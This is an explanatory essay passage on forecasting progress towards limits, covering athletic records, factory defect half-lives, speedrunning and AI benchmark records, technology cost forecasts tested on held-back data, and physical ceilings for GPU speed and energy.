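|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 2:20:42 | |
| 1967 | 2:09:36 | 44 |
| 1988 | 2:06:50 | 8 |
| 2003 | 2:04:55 | 8 |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 13 |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 22 |

Up to 1988, the men's marathon record seemed to be approaching a limit, with the gap shrinking exponentially. In a curve through the first three records, the gap halves about every 7 years and the limit is just under 2:06:30. The record was already below that limit by 2003, and progress then sped up. In London in April 2026, Sabastian Sawe took 65 seconds off the record (World Athletics, *Ratified*, 2026), and two other men also beat the old time.

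A 2008 forecast came much closer but also failed. Mark Denny of Stanford University, quoted by the blogger Keith Lyons, estimated a man's top speed over a marathon at 5.83 metres per second, which gives a time of about 2:00:38. Kelvin Kiptum ran 3 seconds faster in 2023, a difference within the rounding of Denny's figure, but Sawe ran more than a minute faster. Linear models have instead been too optimistic. Sports Performance Bulletin's *What are the absolute limits to human performance levels?* mentions some that predicted a two-hour marathon by 2004, 22 years too early.

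Equipment may explain part of the recent gains. Sawe and the runner-up both wore a new Adidas shoe that weighs less than 100 grams, according to NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026). Race conditions also matter. Eliud Kipchoge ran 1:59:40 in 2019 with rotating pacemakers and a car projecting a line on the road, but officials didn't count it as a record. The fastest time the rules allow is a different limit from the fastest time a person can run, and it changes when officials approve new shoes.

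Records jumped more sharply in swimming. Lyons cites an AFP report that swimmers in full-body suits broke 25 records in 2008 and 47 in 2009, before officials banned the suits. A forecaster in early 2008 could hardly have predicted this. Berthelot and colleagues made their forecast on the condition that circumstances stay the same, but that condition makes the forecast hard to use because new equipment and rules have changed sporting records throughout their history.

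Two forecasts of 100 metres times for 2008 were accurate but disagreed about the long run. The Conversation's *Can the ultimate 100 m time be predicted* reports that a straight line gave 9.73 seconds for the Olympic final, while a model by Kuper and Sterken, with an ultimate limit of 9.55, gave a world record of 9.71. Usain Bolt won the final in 9.69. The straight line, however, implies that sprinters will eventually run the race in zero seconds. A year later Bolt ran 9.58, only 0.03 seconds above Kuper and Sterken's limit. He and others had taken 0.19 seconds off the record in four years, about as much as sprinters had gained in the 37 years before 2005. Human Kinetics' *100 metre sprint world record could go as low as 9.48 seconds* (2008) gives Denny's limit as 9.48 seconds, a tenth of a second below Bolt's 2009 time.

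None of this refutes the forecast that half of all events would be near their limits by 2027, and many records have hardly moved. A follow-up by the same group, *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement*, found no improvement since 1993 in 64% of track and field events, although swimming began a second rise in 2000. That study used Gompertz curves, so the group didn't treat the exponential as the only suitable shape. A later review, *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?*, argues for a plateau because several kinds of curve level off. It also acknowledges that exponential and S-shaped models give impossible or constant values before about 1900.

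A fair test in 2027 would count all 125 events for which Berthelot and colleagues made a forecast. The model looks worse than it is if only the marathon and the pole vault are counted, and better if only events with old records are. The pole vault record, for example, was 6.14 metres in 2007, and Armand Duplantis has since raised it to 6.31 metres.

### Half-lives for factory defects

In 1988 Arthur Schneiderman, who managed quality improvement at the American chip maker Analog Devices, proposed that the defect rate in a well-run improvement programme halves at regular intervals. He had compared many projects and found half-lives ranging from weeks to years. The half-life seemed to depend mainly on how many parts of an organisation had to cooperate. As a guide, he suggested half-lives of about 3 months for a problem inside one department, 9 months for one that crosses departments and 18 months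 for one that involves outside companies.

Here the target is zero defects, so nobody has to estimate a limit from the data. The rule also lets a manager judge a project early. If a problem inside one department causes 800 defects per million parts and the half-life is 3 months, defects should fall to 400 after 3 months and 50 after a year. A team that still has 700 after 3 months is either working on a harder problem or handling it badly.

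Using the rule as a forecast is riskier, because teams tend to write up projects that worked, and a project that stalled after one good month is unlikely to appear in a collection of half-lives. Analog Devices also set half-lives as goals for its managers. When performance reviews depend on a straight line, people have a reason to define "defect" in ways that keep it straight, so the line reflects their incentives as well as the difficulty of the faults.

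Between 1987 and 1990, defects in the company's shipped products fell about tenfold, which is a half-life of about 11 months. John Sterman, Nelson Repenning and Fred Kofman reported in a 1997 paper that manufacturing had improved faster than product development, where half-lives are longer, so the factories could make more than the company could sell. Layoffs followed, and workers had less reason to support a programme that might eliminate their jobs. The rate constant depended on the workers' continued effort, so success in closing the gap reduced the rate at which it closed.

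### Irregular steps and moving limits

Studies that start with a set of technologies, instead of a curve, find less regular progress. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, among them computer monitors and printers. Most marketing textbooks of the time taught that each technology follows a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis found irregular steps, with long periods of little or no improvement followed by large jumps. Some technologies improved sharply again after they seemed to have matured, and rival technologies could overtake each other more than once.

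Silicon cells had such a flat stretch from 2017 to 2022, and so did Intel's chip density between its waves. A curve fitted during a flat stretch puts the limit just beyond the current record, as in the silicon and marathon examples. Each further year without a new record makes this false limit seem more certain.

In 1992 Clayton Christensen examined the components that determine how much data fits on a computer disk, including the heads that read and write it. Manufacturers had long made these heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and many engineers expected the material to reach a limit. Some companies therefore switched early to heads made from thin metal films. Others kept refining ferrite and reached recording densities well above those at which their competitors had abandoned it.

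The companies worked with the same material and physics, so the lower "limit" can't have been a property of ferrite. It reflected how much further one company thought it could go, or how much it was willing to spend. A company that believes it is near a limit moves its engineers to other work, and its progress then slows as predicted. Someone who looked only at that company's record would see a smoothly shrinking gap, and would need to check its competitors to discover that the limit was wrong.

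## Testing forecasts on data held back

The silicon forecast was a small test on held-back data, because its curve used only the records of 1954 and 1999 and could be checked against later ones. By July 2026 it was off by 0.3 percentage points, while a forecast of no progress after 1999 was off by 3.1. But for gallium arsenide, whose record has stood since 2018, the best forecast that year was no change. Choosing between growth formulas requires testing them on many series, including some where progress was disappointing.

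### Running the test

The forecaster picks a cut-off date, hides all later data, fits each candidate formula to the remaining data, and records forecasts for the hidden dates before looking at the hidden data. The forecaster also has to choose the target, the unit and the list of series using only information available at the cut-off. For example, a test of SWE-bench Verified forecasts made in 2025 can't use a ceiling of 83.6%, because that figure comes from a 2026 audit.

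Errors in forecasts of percentages can be measured in percentage points. For costs, the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome is better, because forecasts of double and half the actual cost then count as equally bad. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The root-mean-square error, which some papers call the L2 error, squares the errors before averaging them, so a few large ones can dominate it. Every formula should also be compared with a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat over short periods.

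One series can supply many forecasts if the cut-off moves forward a year at a time. With 20 yearly values, and five yearly changes used for each fit, there are 105 pairs of cut-off and later date. The resulting forecasts aren't independent, because one sudden jump throws off every forecast that spans it. Farmer and Lafond (2015) accounted for this in *How predictable is technological progress?* They simulated technologies that followed their model exactly, ran the whole test on those, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

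### Speedrunning records

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules, and each set of rules for a game is a category with its own world record. Erdil and Sevilla studied these records because they are plentiful, precise and all in the same unit. They took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 records by October 2022, which gave 25 categories and 1,731 records.

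Their model forecasts the size of the next improvement. If R is the record time and n counts the records so far, the improvement is s = ln(Rₙ/Rₙ₊₁), roughly the proportion by which the time falls. The model is

ln s = α + β·ln n + noise

This is a power law in the record number. With β = −1, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth the size of the first. Each category has its own α and β, but the random effects model assumes they come from bell curves shared by all 25 categories, so the estimates for a category with few records also rely on data from the others.

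Erdil and Sevilla fitted this model to the first 10 records of each category and forecast the other 1,481 improvements. The methods in the two lower rows of the table had an advantage because they could use every earlier record in a category, not just the first 10.

| Forecast of the next improvement | Root-mean-square error (%) | Mean absolute error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.332 | 0.768 |
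| Power law, information shared across categories | 3.203 | 0.591 |
| Power law, each category fitted alone | 3.221 | 0.615 |
| Moving average of past improvements | 3.319 | 0.678 |

The shared power law cut the mean absolute error by 23% but the root-mean-square error by only 4%. A few huge improvements, which no method predicted, accounted for most of the squared error. Sharing information across categories helped most when records were scarce. With 30 records per category, fitting each category separately did slightly better.

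All of these forecasts assume that a record falls. Forecasting for a given date also requires predicting when, which Sevilla had failed to do in 2021. Extrapolating record times by date did no better than assuming no change. Using each record's position in the sequence instead gave a much closer fit, and its forecasts of each category's last record beat the assumption of no change. The likely reason is that the number of records, unlike the date, roughly tracks how much effort players have put into a game. Wood found something similar at Tandem, where processor time worked but calendar time didn't.

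To forecast when records would be set, Erdil and Sevilla added a simple model of the waits between records. They started from each record between the 15th and the 45th in every category, simulated many possible futures, and forecast what the record would be eight weeks later. Their error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for a forecast of no change. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table because a record can go unbroken for eight weeks.

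### The test on AI benchmarks

The machine learning data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, with at most 13 per benchmark, collected up to November 2021. The paper converted each error rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then modelled the drop in log-odds from one record to the next. In one version of the model the drops shrink as a power of the record number, and in the other they shrink by a constant factor with each record, which the paper calls exponential decay.

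The test used 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements each. Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each benchmark, fitted the models to the 967 earlier improvements and forecast the 254 they had held back.

| Forecast of the last improvement | Root-mean-square error (%) | Mean absolute error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04 | 16.9 |
| Exponentially decaying improvements | 17.3 | 10.8 |
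| Power-law decay | 16.93 | 10.61 |

Both models clearly beat a forecast of no change, but that is an easy test to pass, because all 254 held-back items were improvements and the no-change forecast was wrong every time. The two decay models differ by less than 0.4 points, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which kind of decay is right. They ran no test on benchmarks by date.

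Erdil and Sevilla's "exponential decay" model is easy to confuse with the shrinking-gap model when citing this result. In their model, improvements on a log-odds scale shrink by a constant fraction per record, whereas in the shrinking-gap model the error shrinks by a constant fraction per year. When errors are small, log-odds are nearly the same as the logarithm of the error, so if each record cut the gap by a constant fraction, the log-odds would change by a constant amount. Exponentially shrinking steps instead add up to a finite total, so the error levels off above zero. Near the top of the scale, their model is therefore much more pessimistic than one in which the gap shrinks exponentially to zero.

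The comparison gives a different result at high error rates. Suppose the error starts at 80% and falls by a quarter with each record, to 60%, 45%, 33.8% and 25.3%. The log-odds steps are 0.98, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.41. A power law fitted to those four steps has an exponent of about −0.64, even though the gap is shrinking at a constant rate per record. Erdil and Sevilla's estimate for real benchmarks was −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46. With about four improvements per benchmark in the fit, that estimate is not evidence against an exponentially shrinking gap, and is only weak evidence for one.

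The test was more informative about surprises. Even after the fit, the 95% interval for the size of the next improvement ran from about one-seventh of the forecast to seven times the forecast. The model implied that about one improvement in fifty would be ten times as large as the recent ones, so a forecaster who fits a smooth curve to a benchmark should expect the record to depart from it occasionally.

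### Exponents and limits

The exponent β decides whether the records in this kind of model have a limit. Treat the record number n as continuous and write A for e^α. The speedrunning model then becomes d(ln R)/dn = −A·n^β, and integrating from the first record to record N gives

ln R_N = ln R₁ − A·(N^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1)

If β is above −1, the power of N keeps growing and the record time falls towards zero. The record time also falls towards zero at exactly −1, where the fraction becomes ln N. If β is below −1, the power of N shrinks towards zero and the record time levels off above zero, at R₁·e^(A/(β+1)), because the improvements shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them have a finite sum.

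Erdil and Sevilla's two fits to speedrunning fall on opposite sides of that line. The first 10 records in each category gave an average β of −1.30, which, ignoring the noise, puts the limit for a typical category at about 64% of its first record. The first 50 records gave −0.93, which implies no limit, though progress is so slow that the record time would still be nearly half the original after 1,000 records. Neither fit's 95% interval for the average contains the other's estimate. The limit that appeared in the early data was gone once 40 more records per category were included, much as the early limits for the marathon and for silicon disappeared when later years were added.

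For AI benchmarks, the exponent was well above −1. Erdil and Sevilla took this as a sign that the benchmarks were "far from saturation" and that progress was not yet slowing. They suspected that most benchmarks have a floor on the error rate and expected the pace of progress to change near it. Their conclusion applied only to the results available in November 2021. Scores on newer tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, have since come close to their ceilings. Even in 2021, an exponent fitted to such short series could hardly have revealed a ceiling that was still some way off.

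### Records from random search

Suppose each attempt on a record is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the record is the best draw so far. After n attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding these probabilities gives about 5 records in the first 100 attempts and 10 in the first 10,000.

Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits between records in both speedrunning and machine learning were roughly constant or lengthened slowly. If people searched at random and made attempts at a constant rate, each wait would typically be about e, or 2.7, times as long as the one before. If one record took a month to fall, the ninth record after it would take nearly 700 years. Erdil and Sevilla thought a look at the data was enough to reject this model.

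The economist Charles Jones avoided the problem in 2021 by letting the number of attempts grow exponentially. Researchers who know N ingredients can try 2^N combinations, so each new ingredient doubles the possibilities and records keep being broken at a steady pace. Erdil and Sevilla objected that anyone free to choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records. This is true, but the objection is weaker when someone has counted the attempts or measured a reasonable stand-in, such as computing power.

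Random search also produces a shrinking gap as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the chance that one attempt lands within a small distance x of the limit is (x/x₀)^c. The chance that all n attempts miss that range is then roughly e^(−n(x/x₀)^c), so the best of them typically lands about x₀·n^(−1/c) from the limit. The gap therefore follows a power law in the number of attempts. If c is 3, halving the gap takes eight times as many attempts. If the total number of attempts grows g-fold a year, the gap shrinks at the constant rate (ln g)/c, the same result as for power-law returns to computing power.

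### Technology costs

The largest tests on held-back data are of cost forecasts. They are directly relevant to the shrinking-gap model because a cost that follows the generalised Moore's law is a gap that shrinks exponentially towards zero.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for predicting a technology's cost, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. Moore's law predicts cost from time alone. Wright's law makes cost a power of all production to date, and a second version adds a one-year lag. Goddard's law uses only the current year's production. The other two formulas, named after Nordhaus and after Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, each combine two of these variables.

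Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data before a cut-off, forecast all later years, and repeated this with successive cut-offs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse at short range, and the Sinclair formula was worse at long range, probably because its extra parameter lets it fit noise. The Nordhaus formula matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

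They report that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. The fitted numbers imply a typical cost error of around 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly 3 after twenty, so the 2.5% should not be read as the yearly error in the cost. The technologies also differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing whether a technology is erratic, like computer memory, or steady, like beer, than from finding a better equation.

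Wright's and Moore's laws forecast almost equally well, partly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Too few technologies had the stalled or irregular production that would make the two laws' forecasts differ. Nagy and colleagues suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, since some computing series had improved faster than exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and again found Wright's law slightly more accurate. The two laws mostly missed in the same direction by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error.

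### A formula for the interval

A forecast also needs a range, and Farmer and Lafond derived one that they could check against real errors. They let the logarithm of cost, y, take a random walk:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. In a random walk the effect of a bad year is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value, whereas a forecast from an ordinary trend line returns to the line the next year. Nagy and colleagues' trend-line forecast for solar electricity began with a sudden drop because recent prices were above the line.

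Suppose the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The shocks still to come have a total variance of τK². The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and its error repeats every year, which adds τ²K²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

When τ equals m, as in a ten-year forecast from a ten-year record, uncertainty about the rate contributes as much to the expected squared error as all future shocks together. Because K is an estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) when measured in units of the estimated K² rather than the true K². That factor is 2 for m = 5 and close to 1 for long records.

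Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula says, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years, and bad follow bad, so the shocks partly add up instead of cancelling. With a parameter θ for this carry-over, the variance becomes

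K²·[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)·(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the forecast errors, and it matched those same errors at nearly every horizon. Averaging separate estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25. The formula with 0.63 is therefore best treated as an empirical correction.

The solar forecast starts from the 2013 module price of $0.82 per watt and uses μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. The median forecast for 2030 is 15 cents per watt, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 2 cents to $1.13. There is a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, that chance would have been about 1%.

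Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried. This is evidence against fitting only the last few years. At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but this bias may be due to chance because there were so few long series.

The selection of technologies probably makes the results look a little too good. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because the complete record didn't show a clear fall in their costs. Someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

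### Contests between curves with ceilings

None of the cost formulas has a limit above zero. The best-known comparison of curves with a ceiling is Meade and Islam's *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995). They fitted 17 growth curves to 20 years of data on the spread of telephones, using 25 series from 15 countries, and scored the forecasts on the following 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" form of the logistic did significantly better than more elaborate curves such as the extended logistic. As with the Nordhaus formula for costs, the more flexible curves fitted past data better but gave worse forecasts.

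Meade and Islam's *Technological Forecasting* (1998) simulated 29 models, grouped into three classes by when growth stops speeding up. Identifying the right class was easier than identifying the best model within it. Combined forecasts also tended to be more accurate than their component forecasts. But real technologies may not follow any of the simulated curves.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) ran a similar test of Sood and Tellis's irregular steps in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, holding back the last five years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. Their model, Step and Wait, forecasts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. They compared it with several alternatives, including exponential growth, the logistic and Gompertz curves, and a forecast of no change. They also built versions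 of the smooth curves that shared information across technologies, so that Step and Wait wouldn't win only because it did so.

Sood and colleagues report that Step and Wait predicted better than the traditional curves, and that Moore's law didn't hold for all technologies even within a single market. Moore's law did well in the study of costs, but the two studies measured different things. Sood's team tracked the best product on sale, which stays the same until someone launches a better one, while costs can fall a little every year. Benchmark records are more like the best product on sale. Over a year or two, a forecast that allows for flat stretches may therefore do better than any smooth curve, although the team was testing its own model and may have been biased towards it.

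### Stating the uncertainty

These tests suggest a way to put a range on a shrinking-gap forecast. For example, the record on Humanity's Last Exam was 61.4% in September 2026, and the forecast could be for the record in September 2027.

With the limit fixed at 100%, the 95% interval for the half-life ran from 14 to 25 months. Extrapolating from the latest record with these half-lives gives a score between 72% and 79% in September 2027. This range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the limit and the shape of the curve.

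The next step is to replace the single limit with several, each with a probability, and to use several curve shapes, also with probabilities. The table gives forecasts for September 2027 from curves through the first and last records. The power law assumes that work on the exam's tasks began a year before the first record.

| Limit (%) | Probability | Power-law gap (25%) | Shrinking gap (50%) | Logistic (25%) |
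|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 68 | 71 | 76 |
| 92 | 50% | 70 | 75 | 83 |
| 100 | 25% | 70 | 76 | 87 |

The weighted average is 75%. The probabilities are judgements. The shrinking gap gets the most weight because it fitted the two middle records better than the logistic did. Changing the shape matters more than changing the limit for this date, though the limit would matter more for a date in the 2030s.

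The forecast also has to include shocks. Farmer and Lafond's formula can be applied to the logarithm of the gap, but four records contain only three changes, and with m = 3 the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is infinite. The size of the shocks, K, therefore has to come from other series. In the cost data, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Applying that relationship to an exam is a guess. It gives a K of about 0.39 and, with a limit of 100%, a 50% chance that the score lands between 67% and 83%. A random walk also lets the gap widen, but a record score can't fall, so the roughly 16% of the distribution where the gap widens becomes the chance that nobody beats 61.4% within the year.

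Breaks in trend are the hardest part to estimate. In speedrunning, only a few of the 25 series showed one and none seemed to have two, so Erdil and Sevilla left breaks out of their model. A forecaster can assume a yearly chance h that the old rate stops applying, which makes the chance of at least one break in τ years 1 − e^(−hτ). With h = 10%, that is 39% over five years. After a simulated break, the forecast continues at a new rate drawn from those seen in comparable series. Forecasters need to add these breaks if they base the interval on the scatter around a fitted curve. If they base it on real forecast errors, as Farmer and Lafond do, adding breaks would count the same risk twice, because those errors already include the effects of past breaks.

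To combine all this, a computer can draw a limit, a shape, a rate, the shocks and any breaks, compute the resulting path, and repeat the process thousands of times. The forecaster then reports percentiles for each date and the share of paths that never reach the milestone. The forecaster should also run the same program on old data with the later years hidden. If its 80% intervals contain only 60% of the hidden results, they are too narrow, and the forecaster should widen them and test again on series that weren't used to adjust them.

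## Applying the model to AI chips

Chip speed has no maximum score, so a forecaster has to derive the target from physics to measure a gap. Epoch AI did this for graphics chips and put the ceiling between 10^14 and 10^15 single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. Some chips on sale in 2026 already exceed the lower figure. Energy per operation also has a lower limit, but it is far below current levels, and performance per dollar has no clear limit.

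### Growth since 2006

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for video games. Epoch AI merged two older data sets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It then divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by about 33% a year.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time, performance per dollar (years) | 95% interval | Doubling time, speed (years) |
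|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 2.31 |
| Common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 2.00 |
| Best of each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 2.69 |
| All with 16-bit figures | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | 2.91 |

The faster growth among machine-learning GPUs may only mean that laboratories started buying better ones. The best GPUs, which make up the frontier series, improved significantly more slowly than the rest. None of these groups came close to "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double every 1.1 years.

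A later Epoch AI survey of machine-learning hardware, which Longterm Wiki summarises, gives similar doubling times of 2.3 years for speed and 2.1 years for performance per dollar. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% growth a year for 2023 to 2025 implies a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this figure differently, so it doesn't show that progress has sped up since the older study.

### Evidence for faster-than-exponential growth

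Fifteen years is a short stretch of computing history. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, analysed six series on storage, data transmission and calculation speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Their formula for performance is

P(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693·|λ| years every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance is infinite. With λ = −0.05, the doubling time falls by about four months per decade. The fitted λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth.

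An exponential that switches once to a faster rate scored better than this formula on five of the six series, after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which is right. The two curves give very different forecasts. A single past switch gives no reason to expect further acceleration, while the formula with a negative λ implies growth that must break down at some date. That date can't be estimated from the data precisely enough to be useful. Nagy and colleagues tested only how well the curves fitted the past, and they warn that such fits are unreliable for forecasting.

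The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a bolder version of the argument with a chart of calculations per second per dollar since 1900. An updated chart adds a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which performs about 21 trillion operations per second and cost $270. A curve drawn by eye through the chart's points has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which keeps shrinking. The curve implies a gain of very roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential. Supporters argue that studies like Epoch AI's cover only one kind of hardware, whose progress follows an S-curve, and that a new kind has always arrived in time to continue the long trend.

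Critics reply that nobody has given a theoretical reason for a double exponential, and that transistors can't be smaller than atoms. Supporters answer that price can fall even when speed doesn't improve, as manufacturing gets cheaper. One critic asked for a test on held-back data, but this is hard to do with a curve drawn by eye.

Performance per dollar seems to have grown much more slowly since 2023 than the accelerating curve predicts. At Epoch AI's figure of 49% growth a year, it would multiply by 3.3 in three years, while the curve's doubling time of 0.93 years would multiply it by more than 9. This is a rough comparison and isn't decisive, because Epoch AI's figure is an average over all the AI chips sold, while the chart uses the prices of single devices.

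### Physical limits

Engineers have made chips faster mainly by shrinking transistors and fitting more of them on each chip. In a 2020 prototype, the thinnest part of a transistor was about 0.7 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, only slightly wider than a silicon atom. Below about 3 nanometres, electrons begin to leak through barriers that should stop them. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected shrinking to slow and level off around 2028.

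Energy sets another limit. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9×10^−21 joules.

Practical switches need more energy than Landauer's bound, because random thermal motion can flip them. The chance of an error each time a switch operates is roughly e^(−E/(k_B·T)), where E is the switching energy. If a chip has 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second, they switch about 3×10^27 times a year in total. Limiting the expected number of errors to one a year requires E to be k_B·T·ln(3×10^27), or 63 k_B·T. That is about 2.6×10^−19 joules, about 90 times Landauer's bound.

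Nvidia's B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At its rated power of about 1,000 watts, each operation takes about 111 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). If a 4-bit operation needs 1,000 switchings, which is a rough guess, thermal noise sets a floor of 0.26 femtojoules per operation. The real floor for present chip technology is probably higher, because chips also use energy to charge wires and lose some through leakage.

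Erasing 1,000 bits at Landauer's bound would take 0.003 femtojoules, nearly 40,000 times less than the B200 uses. Reversible computing could in principle use even less energy because it avoids erasing bits, but it needs more operations and more space. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a system with a given energy can change state, but that limit is too far away to affect any forecast for chips.

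A forecaster can use these numbers to apply the shrinking-gap model to energy. Epoch AI estimates that performance per watt improves by 40% a year. At that rate, energy per operation halves every 2.06 years. The table starts from the B200 and compares three floors.

| Floor (femtojoules) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 3.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.26 | 20.9 | 4.1 | 0.39 |
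| 2.6 | 22.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

For the next five years, the choice of floor changes the forecast by at most 10%, less than the uncertainty in the 40%. It begins to matter in the 2030s, and only if the true floor is near the top of this range. (Plotted as operations per joule, the same forecasts are an exponential and two logistic curves.)

### How Epoch AI found a ceiling for GPUs

The ceiling of 10^14 to 10^15 comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI started with 21 candidate features and kept two: the number of cores (the units that do the arithmetic) and the process size. The process size is the "5 nanometres" or similar in a manufacturer's description. It no longer measures any one part of a transistor, but it has closely tracked the smallest part. The fitted formula is

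log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92·log₁₀(cores) − 0.40·log₁₀(process size)

The formula explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by only 32%. Smaller transistors therefore help mostly by making room for more cores.

Epoch AI then extended the past trends in both features until each reached a limit. The limit on process size varied between simulations but was typically around 1.5 nanometres. Once process size reaches its limit, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest number in the data is 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning have had at least 2.4 million. Epoch AI drew the lower limit on transistors per core from a distribution centred a little above 1.3 million.

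Each of the 1,000 simulated paths rises exponentially, bends when transistors stop shrinking (median date 2030), and goes flat when cores can't get any simpler (median date 2033). Most paths go flat between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. Progress continues at full speed until it reaches a limit, so the paths don't follow a shrinking gap.

The range could be too high or too low because it depends on assumptions that may not hold. Epoch AI didn't model heat explicitly or allow for chips stacked in three dimensions, and it assumed transistors would keep shrinking at the old rate until shrinking stopped. The same method applied to the median GPU instead of the best one gave a higher ceiling, 3×10^14 to 5×10^15, although the ceiling should be the same for both. Epoch AI trusts the figure for the best GPUs more, but the discrepancy suggests the method's estimate of the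 ceiling is uncertain by at least a factor of several.

The formula underestimates the peak performance of two later Nvidia chips. The RTX 4090, from 2022, has 16,384 cores and is made on a 5-nanometre process. The formula gives about 46 trillion operations per second, but the card's actual peak is 83 trillion. For the RTX 5090, from 2025, with 21,760 cores and a similar process, the formula gives 59 trillion and the actual figure is 105 trillion. Higher clock speeds, which the formula leaves out, probably explain much of the difference. If future chips exceed the formula's estimates by the same factor, the ceiling is nearly twice as high as Epoch AI estimated.

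The RTX 5090 is already just above 10^14 FLOP/s, and AMD rates its MI300X, launched in December 2023, at 1.63 × 10^14, partly because it stacks chips, which the study excluded. Both are below 10^15, so neither contradicts the upper end of the range. Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 10^15 around 2030, but that would take six times the MI300X's performance.

### A forecast from 10^14

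Suppose the best chip performs 10^14 operations per second today and the ceiling is 10^15. The gap is then one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. If the gap in orders of magnitude halves every 5 years, speed after t years is

P(t) = 10^(15 − 2^(−t/5))

After 5 years, the gap is half an order of magnitude, so the speed is 10^14.5, or about 3.2×10^14 FLOP/s. After 10 years, the gap is a quarter of an order of magnitude and the speed is about 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s. If the speed instead doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach 4×10^14 FLOP/s after 5 years and the ceiling after 2.5·log₂(10), or about 8.3 years. The last column of the table gives the gap in FLOP/s rather than orders of magnitude, starting at 9×10^14.

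| Years from now | Gap in orders of magnitude halves every 5 years | Doubling every 2.5 years up to the ceiling | Gap in FLOP/s halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 10 | 9.4 |

*Speeds in units of 10^14 operations per second.*

For the first two and a half years, the forecasts in the second and third columns are almost the same, so new chips won't soon show which is right. The forecasts differ most when the doubling curve reaches the ceiling. The other curve is then still below half the ceiling.

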